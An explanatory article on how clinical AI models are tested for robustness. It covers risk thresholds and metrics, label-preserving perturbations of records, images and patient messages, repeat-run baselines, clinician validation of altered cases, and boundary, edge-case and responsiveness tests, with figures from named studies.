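# Testing clinical AI with altered and extreme inputs, and what one robustness score can show

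## How a clinical model reaches a decision, and what robustness means

Robustness testing of clinical AI means deliberately changing the input to a medical model and checking how the output changes. A clinical model is software that turns patient data into a risk score, a diagnosis, a triage level (how soon somebody needs care) or advice. Such a model can do well on ordinary test patients and still give a different answer when a nurse records a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, a patient words a symptom differently, or an X-ray is slightly darker. It can also miss a patient whose values lie at the edge of its training data. Developers and hospitals often combine the test results into one robustness score and check whether it meets a pass mark. How useful that score is depends on how the model turns data into a decision.

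### From input to score to decision

Most models that run on patient records work in two steps. First, the model combines predictors, such as age, lab results and vital signs, into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the patient's risk. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age, the blood marker CA125, the tumour's diameter and several ultrasound findings. Second, to turn the risk estimate into a decision, the model compares it with a decision threshold and raises an alert or calls the case positive if the estimate is at or above that threshold.

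A threshold of 50% is a common default, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on validating medical devices. But the choice is really a medical one. For a model whose risk estimates are correct, Wynants and colleagues set the threshold at

harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + benefit of a true positive).

The ADNEX calculation uses a harm of 5 for unnecessary surgery, roughly the percentage of women who would suffer severe complications. It uses a benefit of 80 for catching a cancer, because about 95% of women with a missed cancer suffer severe harm or die, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is caught. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. By the same formula, leaving the threshold at 50% implies that a needless intervention does exactly as much harm as a needed one does good, which doctors rarely believe.

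The threshold also matters for robustness because it turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision. With a threshold of 0.5, two patients with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite decisions despite having nearly the same estimated risk. Similarly, if a slight change in one patient's input raises the score by 0.02, the decision reverses if the original score was 0.49 but stays the same if it was 0.10.

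Imaging models mostly follow the same two steps, with pixels in place of lab values. Language models instead take in text and produce text. The decision, such as "go to the emergency department tonight", is part of that text, often with no score that a user could see. A tester therefore has to identify the decision in each answer before making any comparison.

### An invented sepsis alarm

An invented sepsis alarm can illustrate the basic measures. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a hospital tries out the alarm on 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have sepsis. The alarm gives each patient one score and alerts if the score is 0.5 or more. It detects 160 of the patients with sepsis and raises 500 false alerts.

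| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 160 | 500 | 660 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,300 | 9,340 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition (200 of 10,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags (160 of 200, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag (9,300 of 9,800, or 94.9%). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly (160 plus 9,300, out of 10,000, or 94.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (160 of 660, or about 24%).

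An alarm that never went off would have an accuracy of 98%, higher than the 94.6% in the invented test, because it would be right about all 9,800 patients without sepsis. It would also miss every septic patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everybody low-risk. In the invented test, the 40 missed patients, who might die, lower the alarm's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while the false alerts lower it by 5.

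The last measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC can't be calculated from the four counts in the table because it depends on the order of all 10,000 scores. Sensitivity depends on the threshold, and Wynants and colleagues warn that a risk model has no single sensitivity. On their data, ADNEX catches 98% of cancers at a threshold of 6% and 76% at a threshold of 50%, while its specificity rises from 61% to 90%.

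*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a real sepsis alarm, the second version of the one that the records company Epic Systems sells to hospitals, on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct and specificity ranged from 83% to 96%. The invented alarm is therefore realistic in that 24% of its alerts are correct, but optimistic in catching 80% of cases at a specificity of 95%.

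With a real alarm, unlike the one in the example, researchers must also decide what counts as one case. The Epic alarm rescores each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the alarm had an AUROC of 0.86 when the researchers counted each hospital stay as one case and 0.62 when they counted each prediction as one.

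All of these measures rely on a reference label, the answer that testers count as correct. Wong and colleagues labelled a patient septic if organ function worsened around the time doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated would count as not having sepsis.

### Robust in what respect, and against what

A model is robust when a stated property of it stays stable under a stated range of changes. The property might be the score, the decision, the sensitivity or the AUROC. The range might be temperatures rounded to the nearest degree or X-rays up to 10% darker. The definition also needs a limit on how much the property can change and still count as stable. Nobody can test a claim of robustness that leaves out the property or the range.

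Van Calster and colleagues show why the property matters with a thought experiment that divides every ADNEX probability by 100. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But no woman now scores above 1%, and the usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, so even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be directed towards the smaller operation. A robustness test based only on AUROC would not detect this change, even though it makes the model useless for choosing the operation.

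The range of changes matters just as much. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied 40 types of perturbation (deliberate, defined changes to an input) to eight kinds of medical image and measured how far task performance fell. When models answered questions about the images without extra training for the task, performance fell by less than 20% for the medical models and by 54% for Google's general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash.

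*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) also reports on robustness, but it tests how models that analyse tissue slides are affected by which hospital a slide came from. Its Robustness Index measures whether cancer type or medical centre is the stronger match among an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. A value above one means that cancer type is stronger, and only one model, Virchow2, scored above one. Both papers call what they measure robustness, but a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, because a high index is not evidence of how well a model handles blurred slides, and a small drop in performance under blur doesn't show whether the model has learned to recognise the hospital.

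### Eight meanings in healthcare research

Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined what researchers in the field mean by "robustness". They started from 8,585 records, kept 274, and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and kind of robustness. They identified eight concepts of robustness.

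| Concept | What varies | Example from the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, usually by accident, during measurement or processing | Noise, blur, rotation or brightness changes in an image |
| Missing data | Part of the input is absent | One feature missing for every patient |
| Label noise | The labels used in training are uncertain | Experts disagree about the diagnosis |
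| Imbalanced data | One class is rare in the data | 11% of COVID-19 patients died, 89% survived |
| Feature selection and extraction | Which features the model uses, and how reliable they are | Ultrasound features under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | Design and training choices | Several values of the training settings |
| External data and domain shift | Population, care setting or equipment | A different CT scanner |
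| Adversarial attacks | The input, altered on purpose to change the prediction | Swapped medical terms in clinical notes |

Tests with altered inputs belong to the first row, the most common, which accounts for 142 of the 526 combinations (27%). A test also covers missing data when the tester blanks out a field that real records often lack. Adversarial attacks alter inputs too, but the attacker looks for any change that breaks the model, while a tester of ordinary alterations picks changes that happen on wards. The distinction is blurry, because the review's one study of attacks on clinical notes replaced words and removed adverbs, which a tired doctor could also do by accident.

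The list has no separate row for extreme inputs, such as a patient with a valid but very unusual combination of values. That patient's data are not an altered version of another input. The closest rows are outliers, which the review classes as input perturbations, and imbalanced data, the least common concept at 3%. A developer could cover every row without testing the model on such a patient.

The review is also old for its subject. Balendran and colleagues searched in March 2023 and found no studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, fill part of this gap by reviewing 33 studies from 2024 and 2025. About half tested misleading prompts, which contain confusing, incomplete or contradictory information, and 39% tested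 adversarial ones. Only 11 of the 33 kept to exchanges that a clinician might plausibly have with the model. So papers often call a medical language model robust or fragile based partly on changes that would seldom occur on a ward.

### Accuracy, new hospitals and repeated inputs

Robustness is easy to confuse with accuracy. The alarm that never goes off separates them neatly: no change to any input can alter its decisions, so on stability of decisions it gets full marks, and it misses all 200 septic patients. Stable accuracy is not the same as stable answers either. If a change to the inputs loses ten patients whom a model used to detect and gains ten whom it used to miss, sensitivity stays where it was and twenty people have received a different answer. (The share of cases whose decision changes, called the flip rate, would pick this up.)

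Performance at a new hospital is another separate matter, usually called generalisation. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on patients from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, on patients from another place, time or setting. External results can vary considerably between hospitals. For the Epic alarm, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and the threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. They suggest that sepsis that begins outside hospital is probably easier to predict, that specialist centres have more complex patients, and that hospitals differ in how quickly they run the blood count that the alarm needs in the first hour. We can't tell from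 their data how much each factor contributed, because hospitals differ in many ways at once.

Some measures change even if the model treats every kind of patient exactly as before. If the invented alarm were used where 10% of patients have sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 800 true alerts and about 460 false ones per 10,000 patients. Its positive predictive value would rise from 24% to about 64%.

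In a perturbation test, by contrast, the model receives the same patient's data twice, with one thing changed. If the model always gives the same output for identical inputs, any difference in output comes from that change. However, the test covers only the changes that somebody thought of. Balendran and colleagues count external data as a kind of robustness and acknowledge the overlap with generalisability. This reflects how people use the word, but the two kinds of test measure different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

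Repeatability, the simplest of the three, means that the same input produces the same output each time. Chang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "reliability" for the consistency and dependability of a model's outputs and "robustness" for performance that holds up despite perturbations or a change of context. A sepsis alarm that applies a fixed formula is perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't show what happens when a temperature reading is off by half a degree. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two identical messages can get different advice. A tester needs to know how often that happens before altering the input. If 6 in 100 answers change when the tester resends the same message, and 8 in 100 change when the tester rewords it, the rewording accounts for perhaps 2 of the 8.

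## Small input changes that should leave the answer unchanged

After measuring how often a model's answers vary on identical input, a tester then changes a detail of a record, scan or message that has no bearing on the patient's condition. This change is called a label-preserving perturbation because the correct answer stays the same. An invariance test compares the model's decisions on the original and altered versions, and the model fails on every case where the decisions differ.

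The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, only that it is the same for both versions of the input. A hospital can therefore run an invariance test on patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. But a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice, as an alarm that never goes off would. The test is also valid only if the change left the correct answer the same, which is harder to establish than it may seem.

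### Three ways to measure a small change

Testers usually want their changes to be small, and they can measure size in three ways. The first is mathematical distance, which for text is often the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, and for an image might be the largest change in any pixel. The second is to compare the change with errors that people and devices already make, such as a dropped letter or a thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees high. The third is clinical meaning, or whether a clinician who saw the altered version would treat the patient differently.

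Changing a single character can change the clinical meaning of an input. Suppose a doctor orders an injection of "morphine 5.0 mg" and the decimal point goes missing, so that the order reads "morphine 50 mg". People drop decimal points often enough that safety guidance tells prescribers to write "5 mg" without the extra zero. A dose of 5 mg is normal for an adult in pain, but 50 mg could stop the breathing of somebody who doesn't regularly take opioids, so software that checks doses should not give the same answer to both orders.

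| Change | Mathematical distance | Ordinary error or variation? | Clinical meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "morphine 5.0 mg" to "morphine 50 mg" | One character | Yes | Possibly fatal |
| "My chest hurts when I climb stairs" to "I get pain in my chest going upstairs" | Most of the sentence | Yes | None |
| Weight of 70 kg to 154 lb | The number more than doubles | Yes | None |
| Temperature of 37.9 °C to 38.1 °C | 0.2 degrees | Yes | Usually none, though it crosses a common cut-off for fever |

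Whether a perturbation is label-preserving depends only on clinical meaning. Ordinary error helps identify changes worth testing, because these changes will occur in the inputs a model receives on the ward. Mathematical distance is mostly useful for making a test repeatable, and capping it does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

### Making the changes

In patient records, the tester edits individual fields. To test units, they might convert a blood glucose of 126 mg/dL to 7.0 mmol/L and change the unit label to match. The record still means the same thing, so the risk estimate should not change. Changing the number but not the label is a different test, equivalent to a nurse entering a weight of 154 pounds in a field that expects kilograms. The patient is the same, but the record is now false, and a model given only the record may be unable to detect the error. The tester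 has to decide beforehand whether the correct response is the original answer or a request to check the weight.

Diagnosis codes allow similar swaps. Type 2 diabetes without complications is E11.9 in the current American coding system and 250.00 in the previous one, so a model that accepts both should treat them alike. E10.9 differs from E11.9 by only one digit but means type 1 diabetes, a different disease. To test the effect of sensor noise, the tester adds a small random amount to each reading, matched to the device's known error, and repeats this many times. With the invented sepsis alarm, nearly all the flips would come from patients whose scores were already close to 0.5.

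Most image changes take only a few lines of code. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, roughly as slight movement does, and gamma correction lightens or darkens the mid-greys while leaving black and white unchanged. Rotating a chest X-ray by a few degrees imitates a patient who wasn't standing straight. Mirroring it is just as easy but moves the heart to the right side of the chest, a rare anomaly that a radiologist would report in a real patient. Scanner effects are harder to imitate because two machines differ in noise, sharpness and image processing at once. Testers can combine several simple changes or train a second model to redraw an image in the style of another scanner.

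An early example from dermatology is *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether diagnostic models were ready for clinics. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) altered the brightness, contrast, gamma, sharpness and blur of chest X-rays and skin images and ran four kinds of neural network on them. In most tests the AUROC hardly changed, but sensitivity and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold shifted. A plausible reason is that darkening every image pushes most scores in the same direction, so the patients keep their order but some cross the threshold. Islam and colleagues also found that training on images with altered gamma, contrast and brightness made one network, DenseNet, steadier under those changes. A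 good result may therefore mean only that the developer trained on the same changes the test uses.

Testers can use simple rules to add typing errors, capitals or blank spaces to a message, or use a language model to rewrite it in another tone. They can also reorder sentences if the order of events stays the same. For example, "I took the tablet and then my lips swelled" describes a possible allergic reaction to the tablet, but the reverse order would not. A language model receives text as a series of short chunks, and a stray space or misspelling that a human reader would barely notice can change those chunks.

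### Graded batteries

A graded battery applies perturbations at several levels to show where a model begins to fail. For images, the levels can be increasing severities of the same change. Islam and colleagues used six severities, and performance changed steadily in one direction as severity rose. For text, the levels are more often different kinds of change.

The *GAPS* benchmark (Chen, Sun and colleagues, October 2025) uses 92 questions built from an American guideline on non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. It defines a clean version of a question and three levels of alteration.

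| Level | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P0 | Nothing | A short, clear question |
| P1 | Wording becomes informal or vague | "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function |
| P2 | Extra details that don't affect the decision | Other illnesses, past medication, lab values |
| P3 | A false or misleading premise | A claim that metformin is ruled out because another diabetes drug is safer |

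The clinical facts are supposed to stay fixed, so the same marking scheme applies at every level. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers gain credit for required content, lose credit for unsafe content, and score zero if they include a dangerous recommendation. On questions about what to do for a specific patient, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 on clean versions, 0.60 with irrelevant details added, and 0.33 with a false premise. Informal wording lowered scores moderately, with the largest drop on questions with limited evidence, but the benchmark has only seven of those.

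P3 tests a different ability from P1 and P2. At P1 and P2 an ideal model could repeat its answer to the clean question, but at P3 it must also notice and correct a false statement. Some P3 versions describe the patient as already started on a drug that they shouldn't have. The correct answer has then arguably changed, because somebody needs to stop the drug. The drop to 0.33 is good evidence that a false premise could mislead Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matters in a clinic where patients and doctors hold mistaken beliefs. An average over all the levels would mix this susceptibility to false premises with tolerance of loose wording.

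### Typing errors, sound-alikes and missing words

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, a smaller model for medical text. All three judged the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and the GPT model and Llama also answered questions about a medical note. The study altered the text with typing errors, sound-alike words ("decease" for "disease") and redaction (deleting words). It applied typing errors and redaction at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, and sound-alikes at 10%, 20% and 30%.

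Performance improved in 38 of 270 settings and fell by less than 5% in another 113, so it was stable or better in 151 (56%). It fell by more than half in 15 settings.

The 270 settings cover only 72 distinct conditions, because eight pairings of model and task were each tested with three kinds of change at three levels. Each condition counts as three or four settings because its outputs were scored with that many measures. The results below count each condition once and are grouped by type of change.

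| Change | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redaction | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Redaction reduced performance the most and accounts for all four of the worst conditions. Joshi concludes that language models are fairly robust to common variations but weaker when words are missing. That describes average performance fairly, but 12 of the 15 worst settings in the full count come from the tweet task, which is barely clinical.

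It is less clear whether redaction reveals fragility. One question in the dataset is about how a drug affected a patient's quality of life and "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the whites of the eyes. The redacted version omits the words "icterus" and "life", so a doctor would have to guess what it was about. This must happen very often at the 50% level, so part of the drop comes from withholding information. Deleting words is a reasonable way to study incomplete messages, but it preserves the correct answer only if the deleted words didn't matter.

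Some of the improvements are suspect for a related reason. One abstract about gallbladder cancer has the reference label "digestive system disease". The model classified it as a neoplasm (a tumour), which the marking scheme counted as wrong. When a perturbation garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the reference label and gained a point. Joshi attributes this to the change weakening a distracting second diagnosis. But the original answer may have been sensible, and the model may have switched only because the perturbation obscured the word for the disease.

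### Subtracting the flips that happen anyway

Joshi's results are averages over many texts, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. Counting the answers that flip gives that number, but a language model's advice can also change when the message is unaltered. A repeat-run baseline corrects for this. The tester runs the unaltered message again, measures how often the decision changes, and subtracts that rate from the flip rate under the perturbation.

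*The Medium is the Message*, an MIT study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues presented in June 2025, tested such changes on patient messages. The researchers took questions from cancer patients and health questions from Reddit, removed cases tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, and altered the rest in nine ways. They used simple rules to change typing and formatting, and a language model to change tone and gender. GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered each message three times. The smaller Llama model also recorded whether each answer, including its own, told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral.

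All nine changes altered the advice on managing at home more often than a repeat run did.

| Change to the message | Extra flips in advice to manage at home (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 |
| Extra blank spaces | 6.4 |
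| All lower case | 6.0 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |

Advice on seeing a clinician or having a test or referral changed less, by about 3 points on average. The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number, because changes from "come in" to "stay at home" were about 5 points more common than in repeat runs. Among cases that clinicians had labelled, wrong advice to stay at home rose by about 4 points, while overall accuracy didn't change.

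The bottom rows of the table, blank spaces and lower case, are the strongest evidence because those changes carry no medical information and still moved the advice by about 6 points. Colourful language produced the most flips, but "really bad chest pain" is arguably a report of worse pain, and a patient who is "maybe" short of breath has given a weaker report than one who is sure. A model that reacts to those words may be doing what a good nurse would do. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are well behind the models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

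Subtraction has a weakness of its own. Suppose a model tells a patient to come in with probability p when it reads the original message and q when it reads the altered one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). An original run and an altered run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference between the two works out as

(q − p)(1 − 2p).

Subtracting the flip rate on repeat runs of the original from the flip rate after a change gives a figure close to the real shift in advice if the model is nearly certain about the original. If the model advises "come in" on half its runs of the original, the difference is zero whatever the change does. If a change moves the model from advising "come in" 70% of the time to 100%, the flip rate is 42% on repeat runs and 30% after the change, so the difference is minus 12 points even though the advice has shifted by 30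 points. When a model is often undecided, it is better to run each version many times, perhaps 20, and compare how often each piece of advice appears.

### Redrawing a patient at another age

A classifier that applies a fixed calculation to an X-ray has no such randomness. However, simple code can't make some changes to an image. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, examined whether models that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, react to a patient's age or sex. Age and sex are nuisance features in this task, meaning they can affect the output but shouldn't decide it. The team used an image generator to make 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, showing the patient as a man and as a woman at eight ages from 20 to 90, while trying to keep everything else about the patient the same.

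Their flip rate is the share of those versions that get a different decision from the real image, averaged over patients. If 4 of a patient's 16 versions get a different decision, that patient contributes 0.25. For an ordinary model trained on one American dataset and tested on another, the rate was 0.143. Among the models the team deliberately biased, the rate was 0.174 for the one whose training data linked old age and disease most strongly, and 0.243 for one with a large fixed bonus added to women's scores.

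This test can detect the fixed bonus when other measures don't. Every woman gets the same bonus, so the order of patients within each sex doesn't change, and neither does an AUROC calculated separately for men and for women. The usual measure of error on real images also barely changed with the smaller bonuses. In a test on the dataset used for training, it was 0.444 with no bonus, 0.445 with a small one and 0.443 with a medium one, while the average error on the redrawn images rose from 0.594 to 0.724 and then 0.771.

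The method is good at ranking models by bias, but the figure of 0.143 is harder to interpret because a flip could come from the change of age or from a flaw in the redrawn image. Even with no bonus, the model's error rose from 0.444 on real images to 0.594 on redrawn ones, which fits either explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on how realistic the generator is. A useful control would be to redraw each patient at their own age and sex and count the flips, which would provide a baseline as a repeat run does for a language model.

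### Checking that the correct answer stayed the same

Suppose a battery has 1,000 altered cases, and nobody has checked that the correct answers stayed the same. In 100 of them the alteration changed the correct answer, perhaps because a rewrite dropped the word "sudden" from "sudden headache". A perfect model would change its decision in those 100 cases and get a flip rate of 10%, while a model that gave every patient the same advice would get 0%. An unvalidated battery therefore measures how sensitive a model is to its input, and a low flip rate could mean either that the model is stable or that it ignores relevant details.

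Automatic checks catch part of this. GAPS rejects a rewrite that alters a named drug, a number or a condition for treatment. But vague wording can get past such a filter. For example, "kidneys not great" could mean a mild problem or one that rules out certain drugs. Five senior clinicians reviewed the benchmark's marking, and the automated markers agreed with them on 90% of the items. This is good evidence that the scores measure each answer's quality, but it doesn't establish that the rewritten questions still had the same correct answers.

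Filtering out unsuitable cases in advance can also miss some. The MIT team dropped conditions that affect only one sex, but kept an example in which a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. CHA2DS2-VASc, a widely used score for stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, gives women an extra point, although European guidelines dropped that point in 2024. Swapping her sex probably wouldn't change the advice on whether to see a doctor or stay at home, but a cardiologist should confirm that.

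Usually, at least two clinicians judge each altered case without seeing the model's answer. They can read the original and altered versions side by side and say whether they would manage the patient identically. This is quick, but it can lead them to accept small differences too readily. Alternatively, each clinician reads only one version and gives an answer, and the tester compares the answers across versions. If the clinicians think the correct answer has changed, the tester drops the case or gives it a new reference label. If they disagree, a third clinician decides. The published results should include the number of rejected cases. In one replication of a triage study, clinicians rejected some of the rewrites they checked.

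*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses separate readers on a larger scale. The study was designed to compare people with models, but its design also suits validating a battery. The researchers made 800 versions of 200 cases. Some versions changed the patient's gender or the tone, and others rewrote the case as a chat between an AI doctor and an AI patient, or as a summary of that chat. For each version, three medical students from a group of 36 read the text and answered the same questions about care as the language models.

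The study reports that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. That measure is misleading here because the models hardly ever advised managing at home, and mutual information can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that gives this advice in 2% of cases and always gives both versions the same answer scores 0.14 bits. A student who gives it in 40% of cases and answers the two versions differently in 20% of cases can score 0.26 bits, and so appear more stable than the model. The repeat-run results in *The Medium is the Message* are better evidence that tone affects models, but they include no human readers for comparison.

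For the chats and summaries, the pattern reversed. The models mostly kept their advice, while the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often when they read a summary. Gourabathina and colleagues offer two compatible explanations: the summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, or language models may be better than people at reading text that a language model wrote. If the summaries did lose symptoms, they weren't label-preserving, and the models' steadiness shouldn't count in their favor.

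The students' answers don't show which it was, partly because the students often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lowest for the summaries. No student saw two versions of the same case, which prevented them from recognising it but meant that every comparison between versions also compared different people. Human readers need a repeat-run baseline as well. If two groups of clinicians read the same unaltered case, their rate of disagreement shows how much of the difference between versions comes from the change of reader.

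## Extreme inputs, edge cases and changes that should alter the answer

Rewording a message or darkening an X-ray does not change the patient's condition. Testers also need to know what a model does when a patient is extremely ill, when a reading is impossible, or when the patient is of a kind the developer did not anticipate. Software engineers choose such inputs with a method called boundary value analysis.

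### Boundary value analysis

The tester first divides the possible inputs into classes that the software should treat alike. A ticket program that charges half fare under the age of 12 should treat a 5-year-old and a 9-year-old identically, so one age from each class is usually enough. The tester then adds values at each limit and on either side of it, here 11, 12 and 13. Programmers sometimes write "greater than" when they mean "greater than or equal to". In this program, that mistake changes the fare only for 12-year-olds, so a test with ages 5 and 40 would miss it.

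The method also works for the hand-coded parts of a clinical model, such as unit conversions and range checks. But the risk model learned its response from data, with no limits set by hand, and it may treat two values from the same class very differently. A tester therefore also needs values from the middle of each class, and has to search for the points at which the decision changes.

### Four limits and the correct response at each

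A boundary condition is an input at or just beyond a limit. In a clinical model, the limit can be the decision threshold, a clinical cut-off, the measuring range or the intended use, and the correct response depends on which of these limits the input has reached.

The decision threshold is a limit on the model's score, so the model should alert exactly at it and stay silent just below.

A clinical cut-off is the value at which doctors start to call a reading abnormal, such as 38 °C for fever. Hospitals build cut-offs into simple scoring rules like the Modified Early Warning Score, which combines blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. According to *MEWS++*, a paper on predicting when hospital patients will deteriorate, these rules trigger alarms at empirically chosen values. The body doesn't change abruptly at 38 °C, so a model should usually keep its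 answer when a reading barely crosses the cut-off. The exception is a cut-off that triggers treatment. If chemotherapy has left a patient with very few white blood cells, doctors treat a fever as an emergency, and software that supports their rule must follow it exactly.

The measuring range is the span of values that a device can measure correctly. A reading outside it is weak evidence about the patient, so the model should reject the input and prompt for a new reading. It should do the same with impossible values, such as a negative pulse. Missing values need their own test because software often fills them in. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, filled each gap with the patient's latest reading or, if there was none, with a value from the normal range. A patient whose breathing nobody ever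 measured therefore appears to breathe normally. Their neural networks also received a marker showing which values were filled in, but a tester would still want to delete some alarming readings and check whether the predicted risk drops.

A model's intended use covers the patients and settings its developer designed it for. If a model designed for adults receives a child's data, it should refer the case to a person instead of producing a score. This limit is easy to overlook because the score can be meaningless even when every reading is valid.

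### A worked example with breathing rate

Suppose the invented sepsis alarm uses breathing rate, in breaths per minute, and its developer intended it for patients aged 18 or over. The sensor measures rates from 4 to 60, and the hospital calls a rate of 24 or more critical. For one 60-year-old patient, the tester keeps every other value fixed, raises the rate one breath at a time, and finds that the score first reaches the threshold of 0.5 at a rate of 27.

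| Limit | Test values | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision threshold, reached at 27 for this patient | 26, 27, 28 | Stay silent at 26, alert at 27 and 28 |
| Clinical cut-off of 24 | 23, 24, 25 | Keep the answer, with a slightly higher score each time |
| Measuring range of 4 to 60 | 3, 4, 5, 59, 60, 61, then 0, −5 and a blank | Accept 4, 5, 59 and 60, reject the rest and ask for a new reading |
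| Intended use, age 18 or over | A rate of 40 at one month, 17 years and 18 years | Score the 18-year-old, refer the other two to a person |

The threshold test checks only that the software follows its own rule. It can't show that 27 is the right alert threshold for this patient. A rate of 25 might mean little in someone who has just walked back from the bathroom, but the tester should worry if the alarm stays silent at a sustained rate of 45.

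A breathing rate of zero could mean that the sensor has come off or that the patient has stopped breathing. If the system silently rejected the reading, staff could miss a patient who isn't breathing, so the alarm should call somebody to the bedside. The last row shows why age matters. A newborn normally takes 30 to 60 breaths a minute, so a rate of 40 is healthy in a one-month-old but an emergency in an adult.

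### Edge cases inside the limits

Edge cases are valid but unusual inputs, and many are rare combinations of ordinary values. Boundary tests can miss them because they usually change one input at a time. For example, a patient who is bleeding internally might also take beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Blood loss normally makes the heart race, but this patient's pulse might be a normal 75. A model that relies on a fast pulse could miss the bleeding, and testing pulse alone would not reveal the fault.

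Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical. Six vital signs with seven test values each give 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations. Engineers often test only enough cases to cover every pair of values, which takes as few as 49 here but can miss a failure that needs three unusual values at once. Many combinations are also impossible in a real patient, such as a diastolic (lower) blood pressure above the systolic (upper) one. Clinicians have to remove the impossible cases and add the ones they have seen go wrong.

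### Responsiveness tests

A responsiveness test changes the patient's condition and checks that the answer changes in the right direction. If an adult's breathing rate rises from 16 to 40, the predicted risk should go up. If "my chest hurts when I press on it" becomes "my chest feels crushed and my left arm is numb", the advice should become more urgent. The tester only needs to know which version of the case has the higher risk, not the true risk of either.

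An alarm that never goes off passes every invariance test but fails every responsiveness test in which the patient should trigger an alert. A model that reacts to every change fails the invariance tests instead, so a tester needs both kinds.

Making a model more robust can also make it less responsive to changes that should alter its answer. A common way to make a neural network robust is a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Pias and colleagues warn that optimising for this could leave a clinical model even less sensitive to a patient who is getting worse.

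### Moving vital signs into critical ranges

Pias and colleagues ran responsiveness tests on two kinds of prediction, using four datasets. Some models use 48 hours of readings to predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The researchers trained these on two American datasets, MIMIC-III (21,139 cases, 13.2% deaths) and eICU (30,681 cases, 11.5% deaths). The other models predict five-year survival for breast or lung cancer from records in SEER, an American cancer registry.

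For the mortality models, the researchers made 177,507 test cases, all but 12 of them from five real patients who survived and had healthy readings. They moved one, two or six vital signs into ranges considered critical in the medical literature, such as a breathing rate of 10 or less, or a blood glucose of 54 mg/dL or less. They kept the altered signs there for all 48 hours, with some random variation, and left everything else unchanged. In 970 cases they instead changed the score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding scores for eye opening, speech and movement.

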